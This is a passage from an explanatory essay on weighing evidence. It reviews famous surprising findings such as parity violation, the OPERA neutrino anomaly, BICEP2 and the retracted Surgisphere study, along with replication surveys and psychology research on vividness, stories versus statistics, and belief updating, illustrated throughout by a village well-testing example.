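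Opus and Sol did so well partly because the prompt told them the correlation. Outside such puzzles, someone has to find it, and Liu and colleagues prove that text alone cannot always reveal it. Two identical reports may come from two observers who saw the same thing, or from one observer and a copyist. Rewording can also hide copying. Programs that compare words failed to group any of the write-ups based on the same advertising brief, while a program that compares meanings grouped them all, though the researchers had built those texts from regular templates. The wording of the well's logbook doesn't help, since ten entries that read "clean" look the same whether or not the tests were independent. The villager would have to ask where the kits came from and whether anyone has tried them on this bacterium.

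## How often a striking single finding has turned out to be right

Scientists have often had to choose between one surprising result and a large body of earlier evidence. In four famous cases between 1957 and 2020, one of the surprising results proved right and the other three did not. In each case, a careful reader could have learned something useful at the time. Surveys of medicine and the social sciences also give a rough idea of how often new findings hold up when repeated.

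### Parity, 1957

Parity is the principle that the laws of physics are the same for a process and its mirror image. By the 1950s physicists had confirmed it many times for electromagnetism and for the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei. They assumed it also held for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. But two particles, called theta and tau, had the same mass and lifetime, and if they were really one particle, its decays violated parity.

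In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the published experiments on weak decays. None had measured a quantity that would differ in a mirror image of the experiment, so the results would have been the same whether or not the weak force conserved parity. They published their survey that October and proposed experiments that could settle the question.

Chien-Shiung Wu tested parity with a low-temperature group at the US National Bureau of Standards. The team cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei, and counted the electrons emitted as the nuclei decayed. If parity held, equal numbers would leave in the direction of the spin and against it, but more left against it. The imbalance reversed when the team reversed the field, and it faded as the cobalt warmed and the nuclei lost their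 alignment. Wu's paper appeared in February 1957, alongside one from a Columbia University team that had found that parity also failed in the decay of another particle, the muon.

Many physicists had expected Wu to find no asymmetry. Wolfgang Pauli wrote that January that he would bet a very large sum on a symmetrical result, and Richard Feynman offered odds of 50 to 1. They had some reason, since a rule that holds for two forces may well hold for a third. But that was an argument by analogy, and Lee and Yang's survey had shown that the earlier weak-decay experiments gave it no further support. Odds of 50 to 1 are also much shorter than the village's 1,024 to 1. Wu's asymmetry reversed with the magnetic field and was soon found with other particles, which was easily enough evidence to overcome them.

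### Faster-than-light neutrinos, 2011

Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos that had traveled 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011 its physicists announced that the neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives their lead as 60.7 billionths of a second, based on more than 15,000 recorded events, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. Together, these uncertainties put the result six standard deviations from the speed of light, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in a billion tries.

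The OPERA physicists were cautious. In CERN's press release of 23 September 2011, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, their spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, said that months of checks had found no fault in the equipment. He declined to draw conclusions about physics, and the team asked others to measure the neutrinos' speed independently.

Readers already had good reasons to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987 astronomers detected neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away. At the speed OPERA reported, those neutrinos would have arrived some four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, put the resulting limit on any difference from the speed of light at two parts in a billion, about 12,000 times smaller than OPERA's effect. The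 supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so theorists could still suppose that only energetic neutrinos travel faster than light. According to Garisto, in *Not So Fast*, they proposed dozens of such models. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow made these models much harder to defend in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* (2011). They calculated that neutrinos moving so fast would lose energy on the way by creating pairs of electrons and positrons, so few energetic ones would have reached OPERA's detector, but it detected many.

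The timing corrections were also an obvious possible source of error. To get the flight time, the physicists had to correct for the delay in every cable and circuit between the satellite clock signal and the detector. One 8.3 km optical fiber delayed the signal by about 41,000 billionths of a second, and an error of 0.15% in that correction would have been enough to create the whole anomaly.

In November the team repeated the measurement with very short pulses from CERN, and about 20 neutrinos again arrived early. The test ruled out one suspected error, in the timing of the protons that produce the neutrinos, but it used the same clock and fiber as before, and the fault was in that equipment. When the team measured the fiber's delay that December, it was 73.2 billionths of a second longer than in 2006 and 2007 because the cable was not properly connected. A slight error in an oscillator's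 frequency had partly offset the effect.

Physicists then used cosmic-ray muons that crossed both OPERA and LVD, a neighboring detector about 160 m away, to work out how long the fault had lasted. The difference between the two detectors' clocks jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, so the bad connection had affected every neutrino in the analysis. The corrected figure was 6.5 billionths of a second, well within the margin of error around zero.

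Meanwhile ICARUS, another experiment under the same mountain, had used its own timing system to measure seven neutrinos from CERN, and all seven had travelled at the speed of light. They were better evidence than 15,000 neutrinos all timed by the same faulty clock. By June 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso had measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

### Gravitational waves and dust, 2014

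On 17 March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the first instant of the universe. Many cosmologists think the universe began with inflation, a brief burst of extremely fast expansion that should have produced such waves. The waves would have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the sky. In a press release, *First direct evidence of cosmic inflation* (2014), the Harvard theorist Avi Loeb called the results a "smoking gun" for inflation.

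Cosmologists describe the strength of the gravitational waves by a ratio, r, which is zero if there are none. Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, put r at 0.20 and found that their data were about 34 billion times less probable if r was zero than if it was 0.20. That figure assumes that any extra signal came from gravitational waves, but dust in our own galaxy also gives off polarized light that can produce the same pattern. In the version a journal published that June, the team acknowledged that it could not rule out dust as the source of the entire signal.

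In May, *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (Flauger, Hill and Spergel 2014) had compared the two explanations using chi-squared, a measure of misfit. Raising *e* to half the difference between two chi-squared values gives a rough likelihood ratio. On the five most relevant data points, chi-squared was 1.1 for waves and 1.7 for dust, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of waves. On all nine points it was 8.5 for waves and 7.2 for dust, a ratio of about 1.9 in favor of dust. The signal had a likelihood ratio of 34 billion against an empty sky, but it barely helped distinguish waves from dust. Jaynes's telepathy data had the same weakness, since deception explained them as well as telepathy did.

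The BICEP2 team had checked six models of the dust, and all six predicted a signal too weak to matter. But the models were not independent, because each assumed, directly or indirectly, that about 5% of the dust's light was polarized, in line with a map that scientists from the Planck satellite had shown at a conference in 2013. Flauger and colleagues pointed out that the Planck scientists had not intended the map for quantitative use, and that a newer one implied higher values. The dust signal grows with the square of this percentage, so in one of the six models a value of 13% would have explained the whole BICEP2 signal.

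A reader in March 2014 could have noticed that BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency, 150 GHz. Dust shines more brightly at higher frequencies and the microwave background does not, so astronomers usually tell them apart by comparing frequencies. Data from an older telescope at 100 GHz provided only weak evidence against dust. BICEP2's value of r also conflicted with earlier indirect limits, which put r below 0.11.

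Repeating the measurement at the same frequency could not have exposed the mistake, because BICEP2's signal was really in the sky, and preliminary data from its successor at that frequency showed it too. Data from Planck, which had mapped the sky at 353 GHz, exposed it. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) combined both teams' measurements and found strong evidence for dust, no significant evidence for gravitational waves, and an upper limit on r of 0.12. According to *Inflation at the End of 2025* (2025), the limit has since fallen to 0.034, about a sixth of BICEP2's original value for r. Stanford's news story on the discovery, *Physicists Find Evidence of Cosmic Inflation* (Carey, 2014), now opens with an editor's note that the interpretation has changed.

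### The Surgisphere paper, 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors gave many patients hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, before anyone knew whether it helped. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. As *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden* recounts, the study associated the drug and its relative chloroquine with more deaths and more heart problems. Three days later the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international trial. France's drug regulator also stopped hydroxychloroquine trials from enrolling new patients.

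The reversal was almost as quick. *COVID-19 therapeutics* gives the sequence. On 2 June *The Lancet* warned readers of serious scientific questions about the study. On 4 June the WHO announced that its safety board had reviewed the available data on deaths and saw no reason to change the trial. On 5 June some of the study's authors retracted it because they could not complete an independent audit of the data.

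On the same day, RECOVERY, a large British trial, stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine because the drug did not reduce deaths. Of the 1,542 patients who received it, 25.7% had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 patients on usual care, a difference that chance could explain. The retraction had only returned readers to the evidence available on 21 May, without showing that the drug worked, and the trial then added new evidence.

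The Lancet study had so many patients that its result was very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size did not show that the records were genuine. They came from a company called Surgisphere, and *Open science saves lives* notes that the data were not public. Within a week, more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter listing problems. For example, the paper counted 73 deaths in Australian hospitals up to 21 April, when the whole country had recorded only 67.

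An earlier study from the same database had also reported an extraordinary result. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, a draft paper that April reported a death rate of 0.7% for patients who took ivermectin and 18.6% for those who did not. Few drugs cut deaths from any infection by a factor of 26. But most readers judged the hydroxychloroquine study by the journal it appeared in. Masquelet (2025), in *Misconduct in science and medicine*, observes that people trust an article in *The Lancet* from the outset. The journal's reviewers had read the manuscript but not the hospital records, so their approval was weak evidence against the most likely problem, which was unreliable data.

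### Highly cited medical claims

In 2005 John Ioannidis, a physician who studies research methods, examined how well 49 famous clinical studies had held up. Leading journals had published them between 1990 and 2003, and other researchers had cited each one more than 1,000 times. Forty-five of them claimed that a treatment worked. Later studies that were larger or better controlled contradicted seven of these claims, found weaker effects for another seven, and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly tested the other 11. So 59% of the 34 properly tested claims held up.

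Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from studies without random assignment, compared with nine of the 39 from randomized trials. For example, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy and vitamin E protected against heart disease, but randomized trials found that they did not. People who take vitamins tend to look after their health in other ways, so an observational study has trouble separating the effect of the vitamins from the effects of those habits. Among the randomized trials, the ones whose claims were contradicted or weakened had been smaller.

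Ioannidis also examined less cited studies from the same journals. Later work had refuted a similar share of them, so fame by itself did not seem to make a finding less reliable.

### When one large trial contradicts many small ones

In medicine, a single new finding is sometimes the most reliable evidence available. In 1997, Jacques LeLorier and colleagues compared 12 trials of at least 1,000 patients each with 19 earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, on the same questions. Across 40 outcomes, the large trials failed to confirm 32% of the benefits the meta-analyses had found, and found a benefit in 33% of the cases where the meta-analyses had found none.

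These figures exaggerate the conflict. LeLorier and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one method gave a statistically significant result and the other did not, even if the two estimates were close. The estimates differed by more than chance would explain in only five of the 40 comparisons.

Some conflicts were real and large. In 1991 a meta-analysis of seven trials with about 1,300 patients found that magnesium injections after a heart attack cut the odds of death by 55%. Four years later the ISIS-4 trial, with 58,050 patients, found that 7.6% of those given magnesium died, compared with 7.2% of those who weren't. ISIS-4 was one trial against seven, but it had about 45 times as many patients.

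### Why early results tend to be extreme

Small trials can all mislead in the same direction because journals often favor significant results. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and a small trial measures its effect with a standard error of 2 points. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means a drop of at least 3.9 points. If journals publish only significant results, every published trial of this size that finds a benefit must report nearly twice the true effect or more, and the average one reports a drop of 5 points. A trial sixteen times larger has a standard error of half a point. Its result is nearly always significant, and its significant results average 2.03 points.

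The first study of a question is often small, and people notice it because its result is large. Later studies tend to come out closer to the truth, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. When trials are selected for their large results, combining them in a meta-analysis gives an estimate that is also exaggerated but has a narrower margin of error, because the same selection distorts all of them.

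### The replication projects of 2025 and 2026

Replication projects cover a broader sample than just famous findings. The largest in the social sciences published its main results in April 2026. It was part of SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed the plan for each test in advance. Most of the tests were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size.

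Replications produced a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers, no significant effect for about 40%, and a significant effect with a different pattern for nearly 10%. The typical effect, measured as a correlation between 0 and 1, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria for success.

Earlier projects had found similar replication rates. The New York Times (2026) describes one in which 39% of 100 psychology papers replicated and another in which fewer than half of 50 cancer-biology experiments did. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on 47 laboratory experiments from biomedical papers. Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average 60% larger than those in the replications.

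A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to tell. When he combined the original and replication in each SCORE pair, using methods that correct for bias in the original, the results were much closer to the replication, but between 59% and 81% of the pairs still gave evidence of some effect. Many of these effects seem to have been real but much smaller than first reported.

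Some results fail before anyone collects new data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to recalculate the results of 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because much of the difficulty came from how the original researchers had cleaned the data and chosen which cases to leave out. In the Surgisphere case, outsiders had no dataset to check.

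A careful repetition of a positive claim in these fields therefore has about an even chance of finding the same thing. That figure already includes the original study's evidence, so treating the study as further support would count it twice. Most of the claims in the sample did not contradict a large body of earlier findings. A claim that did would presumably be less plausible at the outset and less likely to replicate, though SCORE did not test this.

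### What separated the finding that stood from those that fell

| Finding | Had earlier evidence tested the point? | Known route to error | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity fails in weak decays (stood) | No | None that fitted the reversals | Another team, with other particles, agreed |
| Neutrinos outrun light (fell) | Yes, mostly at lower energies | A long chain of timing corrections | Another clock showed no effect |
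| Gravitational waves from inflation (fell) | Only indirectly | Dust, with one main frequency | Another frequency revealed the dust |
| Hydroxychloroquine raises deaths (retracted) | Very little | Records that outsiders could not check | A randomized trial found no clear difference |

The last column is the most informative, but nobody could fill it in on the day of the announcement. The other two could be filled in almost at once. A reader who considered only the amount of earlier evidence would have rejected Wu's result along with OPERA's. A reader who asked what that evidence had tested could have told the two cases apart. The AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture resembles Wu's case, because the earlier evidence had little bearing on the question.

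People who go by the strength of evidence can accept all four outcomes, but only by setting the likelihood ratios in hindsight. OPERA's six standard deviations and BICEP2's figure of 34 billion accounted for chance, but not for OPERA's loose cable or most of the uncertainty about dust in BICEP2's result, which turned out to be far more probable explanations. People who trust the larger body of evidence would have done well on neutrinos and gravitational waves. On hydroxychloroquine they had no large body of evidence to trust, and distrusting unsupported sources would have served them better than counting earlier findings.

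Repeating a test helps only if the repeat changes whatever might have gone wrong. Suppose the village laboratory's false alarm rate is 1%, with 0.9% from swapped bottles and 0.1% from faulty chemistry. If the laboratory tests the same bottle again and finds the bacterium again, the odds that the water is clean fall only from about 10 to 1 to about 9 to 1, because the second test checks only the chemistry. OPERA's November repeat was like this second test of the same bottle. ICARUS used a separate clock, which was like having a second laboratory test a fresh bottle.

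### How far famous cases can be trusted

Three of the four striking findings turned out to be wrong, but this is not an estimate of how often such findings are wrong. People remember these cases because they were dramatic, and a public reversal is more dramatic than a result that everyone soon accepted. In 1998, two teams found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which most cosmologists did not expect. Physicists accepted the finding within a few years because the teams could compare their results, and writers on scientific error rarely mention it.

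Other true findings drew little attention at the time. In 1928, almost thirty years before Wu's experiment, Richard Cox and two colleagues bounced electrons from a radioactive source off metal targets and found an unexpected asymmetry. Physicists later recognized it as a probable sign that parity fails in weak decays. Anyone who compiled a list of striking findings in 1950 would have left it out or counted it as a mistake.

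Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. This is less of a problem for Cohen and Glashow, Flauger and colleagues, and the signers of the open letter, who all wrote down their doubts before the outcome was known. But Pauli also wrote his down, and he was wrong. A fair test of a reader's judgment would include every striking claim she doubted or believed, with her reasons at the time.

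The surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers chose their samples by a rule, but the samples are still limited. Ioannidis studied only highly cited papers. The SCORE team drew its papers at random but left out negative results, and it could repeat only those studies for which it found willing researchers and enough resources. None of these samples consists of findings that contradicted a large body of earlier evidence, so the success rate of such findings remains unknown.

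## Whether people give vivid items too much weight

The psychologists Nisbett and Ross argued in their 1980 book *Human Inference* that people give vivid information more weight than it deserves as evidence, and dull information less. They defined vividness as concreteness, emotional interest and closeness. If they were right, the photograph of the colonies would help the laboratory's report overturn the ten clean readings even if the photograph didn't change the report's likelihood ratio.

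They used "closeness" to mean closeness in time, in space or through the senses. A neighbor's account of falling ill last week after drinking from the well is therefore very vivid, while a column of test results is hardly vivid.

### One Volvo and ten psychology courses

*Popular induction* (Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues, 1982) illustrates the idea with a car buyer choosing between a Volvo and a Saab. A consumer magazine reports that Volvos have the better repair record, based on several hundred owners. Then someone at a party describes his brother-in-law's Volvo, which broke down repeatedly until the owner sold it for scrap. The story adds one car to a sample of several hundred, so it should hardly change the buyer's opinion, but Nisbett and colleagues doubted that many buyers would give it so little weight.

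In 1977, Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett tested whether people give vivid items too much weight, using University of Michigan students who planned to major in psychology. Some students read the average ratings that earlier students had supposedly given to each of ten courses. Others listened to a panel of older students, a few of whom rated each course aloud and added brief comments. The panel's ratings averaged the same as the written ones. The panel had a large effect on which courses the students planned to take, while the written averages had little effect, although they represented far more people.

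This shows that the panel had more influence, but not that it had too much. The comments contained information that the averages lacked, such as why a course was hard, and a student might reasonably care about that. Nobody can calculate how much the panel should have influenced anyone.

A 1980 experiment by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett came closer to showing a mistake. They showed people a videotaped interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. They told some viewers that he was typical of prison guards and others that he was very unusual. The interview changed viewers' opinions of guards in general about as much in both cases. A very unusual guard is almost no evidence of what other guards are like, so the viewers who were told he was unusual gave him too much weight.

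### Doubts about the effect

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all." Most of the experiments had given people the same message in a vivid and a dull form, for example with and without photographs, or in concrete and abstract words. The vivid form usually persuaded no better. The main exception was that individual case histories often influenced people more than statistics did. Taylor and Thompson attributed this more to people's poor use of statistics than to the power of vividness.

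The two explanations call for different remedies. If the photograph misleads the villager, she should read the report without it. If she cannot see how strong the evidence from ten readings is, removing the photograph will not help, but it could help to tell her that a contaminated well passes all ten tests only about once in 2,900 times.

In a 1988 paper, Taylor and Thompson, with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood, suggested why so many people believe in the effect. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes more than the dull ones did. Perhaps people notice and enjoy vivid messages and assume they must also be convincing. The evidence for the absence of an effect was thin, however. Blondé and Girandola, whose survey of this research comes next, could take attitude data from only 33 of the participants,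 too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Vivid wording can also make a message less persuasive. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly reported in 1993 that students who heard a vividly worded editorial agreed with it less than students who heard a plain version. They attributed this to the colorful details distracting listeners from the argument.

### Forty-three experiments combined

Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments that randomly assigned people to vivid or dull versions of a message. They report 7,575 participants, but this counts people twice in the 17 experiments that measured both attitudes and intentions. The samples they list add up to 5,188.

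They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The vivid version moved attitudes by an average of 0.31 and stated intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the vivid message will have the more favorable attitude about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

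| | Effect on attitudes | Effect on intentions |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.31 (37 experiments) | 0.39 (23 experiments) |
| Without outliers | 0.17 (31 experiments) | 0.22 (19 experiments) |

When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, both effects remained statistically significant but shrank by more than two fifths, although the two write that their findings did not change. The largest effect on intentions, 2.22, came from a Dutch experiment with 118 people that compared a personal story with statistics.

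Even the smaller figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a nonsignificant result without giving the averages, and those experiments probably found small effects. The smaller experiments also tended to find larger effects, which often happens when researchers publish only their successes. A test for this pattern fell just short of significance, with *p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions. Blondé and Girandola concluded that publication bias was unlikely, but a test on so few experiments could easily miss it.

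The results varied widely, partly because the researchers made messages vivid in 12 different ways. Personal testimony affected intentions more than other methods, though only five experiments tested its effect on intentions. Vividness had more effect on attitudes when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as testing for HIV. A report of contaminated water is a negative topic, so a photograph may add less to it than to an advertisement.

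Blondé and Girandola's results therefore support a small effect of vividness on persuasion. They don't show that people give vivid items too much weight, because there is no correct attitude or intention to compare theirs with. Most of the experiments also tested one message at a time, while the villager has to weigh a vivid report against a body of dull evidence.

### What people remember a day later

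More recent experiments suggest that the difference between vivid and dull information appears mainly after a delay. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann asked about a thousand people to estimate, for each of three invented products, the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Participants knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so their estimates should have started at 50%.

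Each participant then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. The statistic gave the number of positive reviews in a random sample, such as 4 of 13. The story gave the verdict of a single review and several sentences about the experience behind it, such as a restaurant customer's encounter with stale fish and a rude waiter. Participants gave their estimates immediately and again one day later.

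| | Immediate change in belief | Change remaining after a day | Correctly remembered the type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the effect of statistics on participants' beliefs faded by 73% in a day, while the effect of stories faded by 32%. The immediate answers were close to correct. Someone using only the numbers would have moved by about 22.0 points on the statistics and 18.7 on the stories. Participants did not overrate the stories at first, and the stories became more influential only because people forgot the statistics faster.

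Emotion seems to explain little of this. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), participants correctly remembered 61% of one-sided stories, 49% of stories with neutral details, and 27% of statistics. The researchers think the main cause is interference, which happens when similar memories get in the way of the one a person wants. "4 of 13" for one product is easy to confuse with a figure for another, but a story about stale fish fits only the restaurant. As the researchers expected, the gap between stories and statistics widened when people had to judge more products. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they read a statistic left their immediate estimates unchanged but gave the statistic more influence the next day.

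For the village, this suggests that the ten readings would fade from memory faster than the report. As a rough illustration, suppose the logarithms of their ratios fell by the same percentages as in the experiment. The tests' combined ratio would drop from 1,024 to about 6.5 and the report's from 990 to about 109. A villager who correctly judged the evidence as nearly balanced on the day of the report, and who then relied on memory instead of the logbook, would think the next day that contamination was about 17 times as likely as clean water. The experiment did not test this directly, because no participant received a story and a statistic about the same product.

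### Stories that people know to be irrelevant

People also find it hard to disregard a story once they have heard it. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed this in 1994 with a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that it had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when participants also read about another cause for the fire, such as arson.

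Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, measured the effect in a setting with a known right answer. Their 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had rated an invented company positively, starting from 50%. They saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short explanation that praised or criticized the company, for instance for its management. They then learned whether the recommendation was about this company or an unrelated one. If it was about another company, it was irrelevant, so their estimates should have gone back to 50%.

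After a bare recommendation, estimates stayed 1.3 points away from 50% in the direction of the recommendation. After a recommendation with a story, they stayed 4.2 points away. The researchers varied the procedure to check whether people had simply missed the correction:

| Version of the experiment | Remaining effect of a bare recommendation | Remaining effect with a story |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
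| The correction appeared beside the question | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Participants had to confirm that they had read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Participants knew in advance that the item was irrelevant | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The story was neutral | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Participants who knew from the start that a story was about another company were still influenced by it, except that the extra effect of neutral stories was too small to distinguish from chance. Musolff and colleagues think that a favorable story brings successful companies to mind and makes success seem more common. They suggest that when people learn the story is irrelevant, they can undo the effect of the recommendation but not that of the memories. Participants also felt surer of their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation without a story, although those estimates were further from the truth. About a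 third of the effect came from people who believed that the story had not influenced them.

It is hard to say how much this would matter in the village, because every participant in the experiment started at 50%. A move from 50% to 54.2% is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Suppose the laboratory withdrew its report after finding that it had swapped two bottles. If the report still influenced the villager by a ratio of 1.2, her odds for clean water would be about 865 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, which makes no practical difference. But if it instead lowered her belief by four percentage points, she would be about 96% sure instead of 99.9%, and would think the risk was about forty times higher than it is. The experiment cannot show which of these is closer to how people react.

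Irrelevant details may also harm beliefs by wiping out what people already knew. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes participants who went back to 50% after receiving information that should not have changed their beliefs. A villager who reacted this way to a rumor unrelated to the water would lose the benefit of all ten tests.

### Evidence that people react too little

In a larger literature, however, people change their beliefs too little, which Ward Edwards called conservatism. He estimated in 1968 that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. In his urn experiment, people commonly answered 70%, which a single red chip would justify, although the draw was as informative as four red chips.

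Augenblick and colleagues, whose experiments suggested that a villager would underrate the laboratory's report, offer an explanation for why people overreact to some news and underreact to other news. People can usually tell which conclusion a piece of news supports but are unsure how strong the evidence is. They therefore judge its strength to be closer to intermediate than it is, which leads them to overrate weak news and underrate strong news. In their card experiment, participants saw one card and judged which of two decks it came from. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

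Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the pattern outside abstract puzzles. They asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to early baskets, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets near the end, which are much stronger evidence. The researchers also applied the excess-movement statistic described earlier to about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the US stock market. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and this excess disappeared or reversed as the outcome approached.

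This offers another explanation for some of the evidence on vividness. One breakdown or one customer's review is usually weak evidence, and on this view people would overrate it because it is weak, even if it were described dully. They would give too little weight to an anecdote that is strong evidence, such as a doctor's account of finding the same unusual bacterium in the well and in three patients, however vivid it is.

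People can also undervalue a body of evidence because they average its parts when they should combine them. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, asked about a genetic trait that affects 1% of newborns. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests err independently. Most people would guess that a baby who tests positive on both has a chance between the two figures or slightly above the larger one. Common answers included 20%, 45%, 70% and 76%. The correct answer is 98.3%, because the odds start at 1 to 99, and a positive result on test A multiplies them by 231 and one on test B by about 25.

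A single clean reading would make a villager who began at even odds 67% sure that her water was safe. If she averages the readings, ten of them also leave her 67% sure, when she should be 99.9% sure. Any contrary report would then seem to have little evidence to outweigh, with or without a photograph. Averaging leads people to give a large body of evidence too little weight, while overlooking the overlap between sources, as Enke and Zimmermann's participants did, leads them to give it too much.

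### Why one rule does not fit every case

People tend to overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news, but this pattern can fail to hold when the strength of the news depends on several factors. Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* that people pay attention to some of these factors and, for the ones they neglect, assume a typical value from past experience.

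Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe experiments on a firm's monthly profits. Some participants judged whether the firm was good or bad, and others forecast its future profits. Forecasting well requires considering both the size of a jump in profits and how long such jumps last, but participants paid more attention to size. They overreacted to jumps that would soon fade, and when jumps fade fast, neglecting this causes larger errors for larger jumps. People can therefore overreact to both weak and strong news. When the researchers drew attention to how long jumps last, participants used that information more but became less sensitive to size.

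Similarly, the strength of the laboratory's report depends on what grew from the sample and how carefully the laboratory labels its bottles. A villager is likely to notice the colonies in the photograph and assume that the labeling is about as careful as usual. She will then overrate reports from careless laboratories and underrate those from laboratories that put numbered seals on every bottle. On this account, the photograph does harm by drawing attention away from the laboratory's error rate.

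Other models also give mixed predictions for the well. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction when information is surprising or noisy and underreaction when it is precise or expected, and the laboratory's report is both surprising and precise.

Some apparent underreaction is reasonable. In *Huge If True*, Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) point out that a figure's extremeness can itself be a sign that it means less than usual. If a company's earnings exceed forecasts by 1% of its share price, investors will think the company is worth somewhat more. If the excess is 100% of the share price, they will suspect a one-time event. In the researchers' model, a rational investor who is unsure how earnings translate into value responds steeply to small surprises and weakly to huge ones. In an experiment with almost 900 people with stock trading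 accounts, time pressure and extra text made this pattern stronger. Reactions fell by about a fourth over the full range of earnings news, but rose by about a fourth for results close to the forecast.

They found the same shape in nearly 250,000 earnings announcements by US firms between 1984 and 2023. The firms hardest to value had the steepest price response to small surprises and the flattest to large ones. If this had been a mistake, their share prices should later have drifted back or caught up more than other firms' did, but the researchers found no sign of that. A villager who gives less credit to an astonishing bacterial count than to a moderate one may be reasoning the same way.

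Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, estimated several biases at once in a laboratory experiment and found that people varied widely, but that most biases averaged out across the group. A group might therefore reach a better estimate than most of its members, provided they did not all hear the same vivid account first.

### Whether the last item counts for more

The report came after the ten tests, and order can affect people's beliefs even when it should make no difference. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of this, the belief-adjustment model, in which people start from their current belief and adjust it for each item:

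for good news: new belief = old belief + weight × (1 − old belief)

for bad news: new belief = old belief − weight × old belief

Here "good news" means evidence for the claim. The size of the adjustment depends on how much room there is to move, so bad news hits a confident person harder than a doubtful one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the villager starts at 50% and gives each clean reading a weight of 0.3 and the laboratory's report a weight of 0.9:

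| Order | After the first part | After everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean readings, then the report | 98.6% sure the water is clean | 9.9% |
| The report, then ten clean readings | 5% | 97.3% |

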